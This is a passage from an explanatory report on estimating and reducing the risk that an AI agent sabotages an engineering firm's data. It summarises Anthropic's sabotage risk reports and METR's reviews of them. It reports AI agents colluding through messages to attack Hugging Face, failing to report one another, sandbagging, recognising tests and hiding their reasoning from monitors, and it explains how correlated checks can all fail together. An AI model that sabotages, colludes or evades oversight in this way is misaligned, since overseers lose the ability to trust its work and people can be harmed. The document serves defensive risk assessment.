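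A model from a different developer is a better second reviewer, though it may not be fully independent. Models from different developers can have very different dispositions, as the fraud scenario in the summer study showed. Models from one developer can also differ, but they may share a weakness. In the same study's labelling test, four Claude models had error rates from 62% to 83%. If the models with the lowest and highest rates labelled the same cases, both were wrong on at least 45% of them.

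Using a model from a different developer doesn't remove every shared tendency. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. Models may learn from much of the same public text, and two models that read the same false table can make the same error, whichever models are used.

Two models may miss the same errors, so a second model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much it adds. The firm can measure this by planting known errors in copies of old projects. Suppose it plants 200, and each model misses 20. If their misses were unrelated, about two errors would get past both. If 12 get past both, the second model catches only 8 of the 20 errors the first missed, or 40%, although it catches 90% of errors overall. The firm should pick the pair with the fewest misses in common, even if another model scores slightly better alone.

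This test measures shared blind spots better than shared motives. A model that would deliberately pass another instance's false figure may still report every planted error, especially if it detects signs of a test. An engineer should therefore give one of the two approvals for the strength table and other dangerous uses, after comparing the figure with the steelmaker's data.

The reviewer also needs protection from being influenced by the agent whose work it reviews. At OpenAI, most agents joined the attack after reading messages from other agents. The reviewer should see the change, the requirements and the original data, but should not be able to exchange messages with the agent that made the change. If the reviewer needs an explanation, it can ask through a channel that an engineer reads.

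It is better to choose the second model before anything goes wrong. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which it could run on its own computers. It had not planned for this and now advises others to have such a model ready. The attackers later turned out to be OpenAI's models, so the choice also meant that the model analysing the attack came from a different developer, a benefit Hugging Face couldn't have known about at the time.

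Finally, agents need an easy way to report each other. The few agents at OpenAI that thought of telling a person either considered it someone else's job or saw no way to do it. The firm can give every instance a simple reporting tool, state in its instructions that reporting other agents is part of the job, and occasionally stage a harmless violation to see how many instances report it. Reports should go to someone outside the project who has the authority to stop the work. The people who received Whitehurst's letters and the alert of 27 June could have acted on them sooner.

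## Combining the findings into an estimate of risk

After the pressure-vessel firm has examined its agent, checks and logs, it still has to decide how much to spend on preventing sabotage. That depends on how likely serious harm is. One way to get a rough figure is to take a single risk pathway, estimate the chance of each step, and multiply those chances together.

### A worked example

The pathway here is the false strength figure, and every number is invented.

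| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the agent can edit the strength table | 100% | Maintaining the table is its job |
| Capability: it can make a change that engineers would believe | 50% | Tests on copies of old projects |
| Attempt: the agent, or a person directing it, tries in a given year | 1% | Little better than a guess |
| Failure of checks: all three checks miss the change | 0.1% to 10% | Each check misses 10% |
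| Harm before discovery: a vessel bursts before anyone finds the error | 20% | The safety margin, and how long the error could last |

The three checks are a code review by a second instance, a set of known-answer tests, and an engineer who reads the agent's summary. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of false figures, or 0.1%. If they always fail together, perhaps because all of them rely on the same corrupted table, they miss 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing. The chance of a burst each year is then:

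Independent checks: 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Checks that fail together: 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If a burst would cost $200 million, the expected loss is $200 a year in the first case and $20,000 in the second.

Most real checks are in between, but even a small overlap can greatly increase the share of false figures that they all miss. Suppose 1% of false figures get past all three checks for a shared reason, and the checks' other misses are independent. If each check still misses 10% overall, all three will miss about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the rate for independent checks. Even if the firm eliminated every miss that the checks don't share, the rate would fall only to 1%.

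Assessors must estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. A saboteur who can choose a believable false figure is also better than average at getting it past a reviewer, so the rate at which reviewers miss honest mistakes will be too low an estimate of how often they miss sabotage. An agent or employee who knows the checks are weak may also be more likely to attempt sabotage.

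The 1% chance of an attempt also combines several threats: a model acting on its own, a model following a person's instructions, and a model that someone has altered. It is better to calculate the risk from each separately and add the results, because a check that stops one may not stop another.

### Which evidence would change the decision

Suppose the firm can measure heated samples of the steel for $5,000 a year, and this catches 80% of the false figures that get past the other three checks. If those checks all miss the same figures, the measurement prevents $16,000 of expected loss and is worth the cost. If they fail independently, it prevents $160 and isn't worth the cost as a defence against sabotage alone. It breaks even when about 3% of false figures get past all three checks.

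The firm can test this by planting false figures. If it plants 100 and each is caught by at least one check, the firm can be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 3%. Someone who knows the checks well should choose some of the false figures, or the test will be too easy.

More capability testing would be less useful. It could at most double the estimate, by raising the 50% to 100%. Strong evidence that the agent could not do it at all would matter, but the firm is unlikely to get that for a current model.

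The main difficulty is the chance of an attempt, which could easily be ten times higher or lower than 1%. At 0.1%, the measurement would prevent at most $1,600 of expected loss, less than it costs. No available test can establish the chance, but the firm can calculate how high it must be for the measurement to be worthwhile. If the checks fail together, it must be above about one in 320 per year. The engineers can more easily argue about whether the chance is above that threshold than about its exact value.

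### How Anthropic rates its own models

Anthropic's assessments use similar steps but don't multiply them. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), examined nine risk pathways. Several involved damage to AI research, such as sabotaging safety projects, planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Others involved a model copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions inside a major government. For each pathway, Anthropic asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's chances of detecting and stopping it, and factors specific to that pathway.

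Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The company rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think the pathways were understood well enough for its staff to agree on one. It acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions, such as changing one number in a table, than about long plans.

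METR saw the unredacted report and internal documents, and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall rating and with the conclusion on each of the nine pathways. Its main objection was that a model might hide a simple goal, or recognise a test, without writing anything down. The lack of suspicious reasoning would then be weaker evidence that the model has no such goal, which would weaken the claims about both secrecy and goals. The firm's three checks have the same problem, though METR thought such hidden reasoning unlikely in Opus 4.

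Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little from appearing unreliable, because people would then give it less access. METR replied that a model might benefit from misleading researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in a separate sabotage report. METR, which again had an unredacted copy and other private evidence, agreed with the rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis. It worried that evaluation awareness had distorted the alignment tests, and knew of some minor misbehaviour they had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are good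 evidence against clumsy or open misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against covert sabotage, which may not show for years.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered several dangers, including sabotage and AI that automates research. METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research. It agreed that this risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An assessor can therefore agree with a rating even if the argument for it can't be reused for the next model.

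Anthropic published an update on Mythos Preview in April, and in August it raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, and renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the higher rating to cyberattacks its models had recently carried out during tests, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

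A rating based on known incidents also depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company disclosed three break-ins in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

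The argument had also changed. None of the August report's eight main claims is that models are unreliable at long, complex tasks, and the only claim about ability is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that a model had severe hidden misalignment across all situations, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did. The case that such a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the belief that none exists. The likelihood that one exists corresponds to the attempt step in the firm's calculation and is just as hard to measure.

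METR had less access for its review of this section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

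By November METR had much better access, this time to assess automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Agents that do more of the research also have more opportunities to sabotage it. Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

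Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE, so the next one after the August edition is due by about February 2027.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has also done its own assessment of companies rather than single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic's pilot had included a similar pathway.

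METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. In the firm's calculation, means corresponds to capability, motive to the chance of an attempt, and opportunity to access and the failure of checks. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. "Plausibly" here means that METR could not rule it out, which is not an estimate of probability.

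METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months. By July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had cooperated for days to break into Hugging Face, although OpenAI itself had launched them.

The participating companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether others took part and left. Companies could also remove private details, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need to stay on good terms with the companies had influenced its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

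METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a second report by early December.

### What the ratings leave out

Anthropic's pilot and the report on Opus 4.6 both excluded sabotage directed by a person. The August report goes a little further and claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That claim addresses models that someone has altered, but the discussion of it takes up less than a page of the 186-page report. It doesn't appear to cover an employee who tells an ordinary model to falsify a figure.

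The ratings also provide little information about critical systems outside AI companies. The pilot concentrated on Anthropic and major governments, where Anthropic expected a model to have the most powerful access. In August, Anthropic considered a catastrophe from outside use unlikely compared with one from its own use. METR's report on the four companies covered only agents working inside AI developers.

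A power company or an engineering firm therefore can't adopt "low" as its own rating. Anthropic is estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a burst vessel that killed ten people would probably not count as one. Its estimate also depends partly on monitoring inside Anthropic, which doesn't protect the firm's strength table. The rating is most useful as evidence about one step, the chance that an unaltered model would attempt sabotage on its own, and the firm has to estimate the other steps itself.

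### Choosing what to do

The firm has four options. It can accept the risk. It can add an independent check, which here is the $5,000 measurement. It can restrict the agent's access, so that the agent can propose changes to the table but only an engineer can enter them, after comparing them with the steelmaker's data. Or it can keep AI out of the step altogether and have engineers maintain the table themselves. The costs below are also invented, and each total includes the option's price and the expected loss that remains.

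| Option | Yearly price | Loss prevented | Total if expected loss is $200 | Total if $20,000 | Total if $200,000 | Total if $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | $0 | 0% | **$200** | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Add an independent check | $5,000 | 80% | $5,040 | **$9,000** | $45,000 | $405,000 |
| Restrict access | $12,000 | 98% | $12,004 | $12,400 | **$16,000** | $52,000 |
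| Keep AI out | $20,000 | 100% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | **$20,000** |

The $200 column applies if the existing checks are independent, and the $20,000 column if they fail together. The last two columns apply if the checks fail together and a burst would do 10 or 100 times as much damage. The cheapest option, in bold, is different in each column. Combining the measurement with restricted access would cost $17,000 and would not be the cheapest option in any column.

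Keeping AI out prevents only sabotage that uses the agent. A dishonest engineer could still falsify the table by hand, and the engineers would also make mistakes. If the firm accepts the risk, it should record the assumptions behind that decision and review them whenever it changes models, gives the agent more access or learns of a relevant incident.

Average cost is a reasonable guide for losses the firm can recover from, such as redoing a design before anyone builds it, but a poor one when people could die. In its August report, Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The firm could do the same by setting a limit on the chance of a fatal burst, then choosing the cheapest option that meets it.

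Suppose the limit is one in a million per year and the existing checks fail together, so the chance is now one in 10,000. The measurement alone would reduce it to one in 50,000, and restricted access alone to one in 500,000, so neither is enough. Together they would reduce it to one in 2.5 million if they fail independently. If the firm can't show that they do, it can keep the agent out of the table for an extra $3,000 a year.
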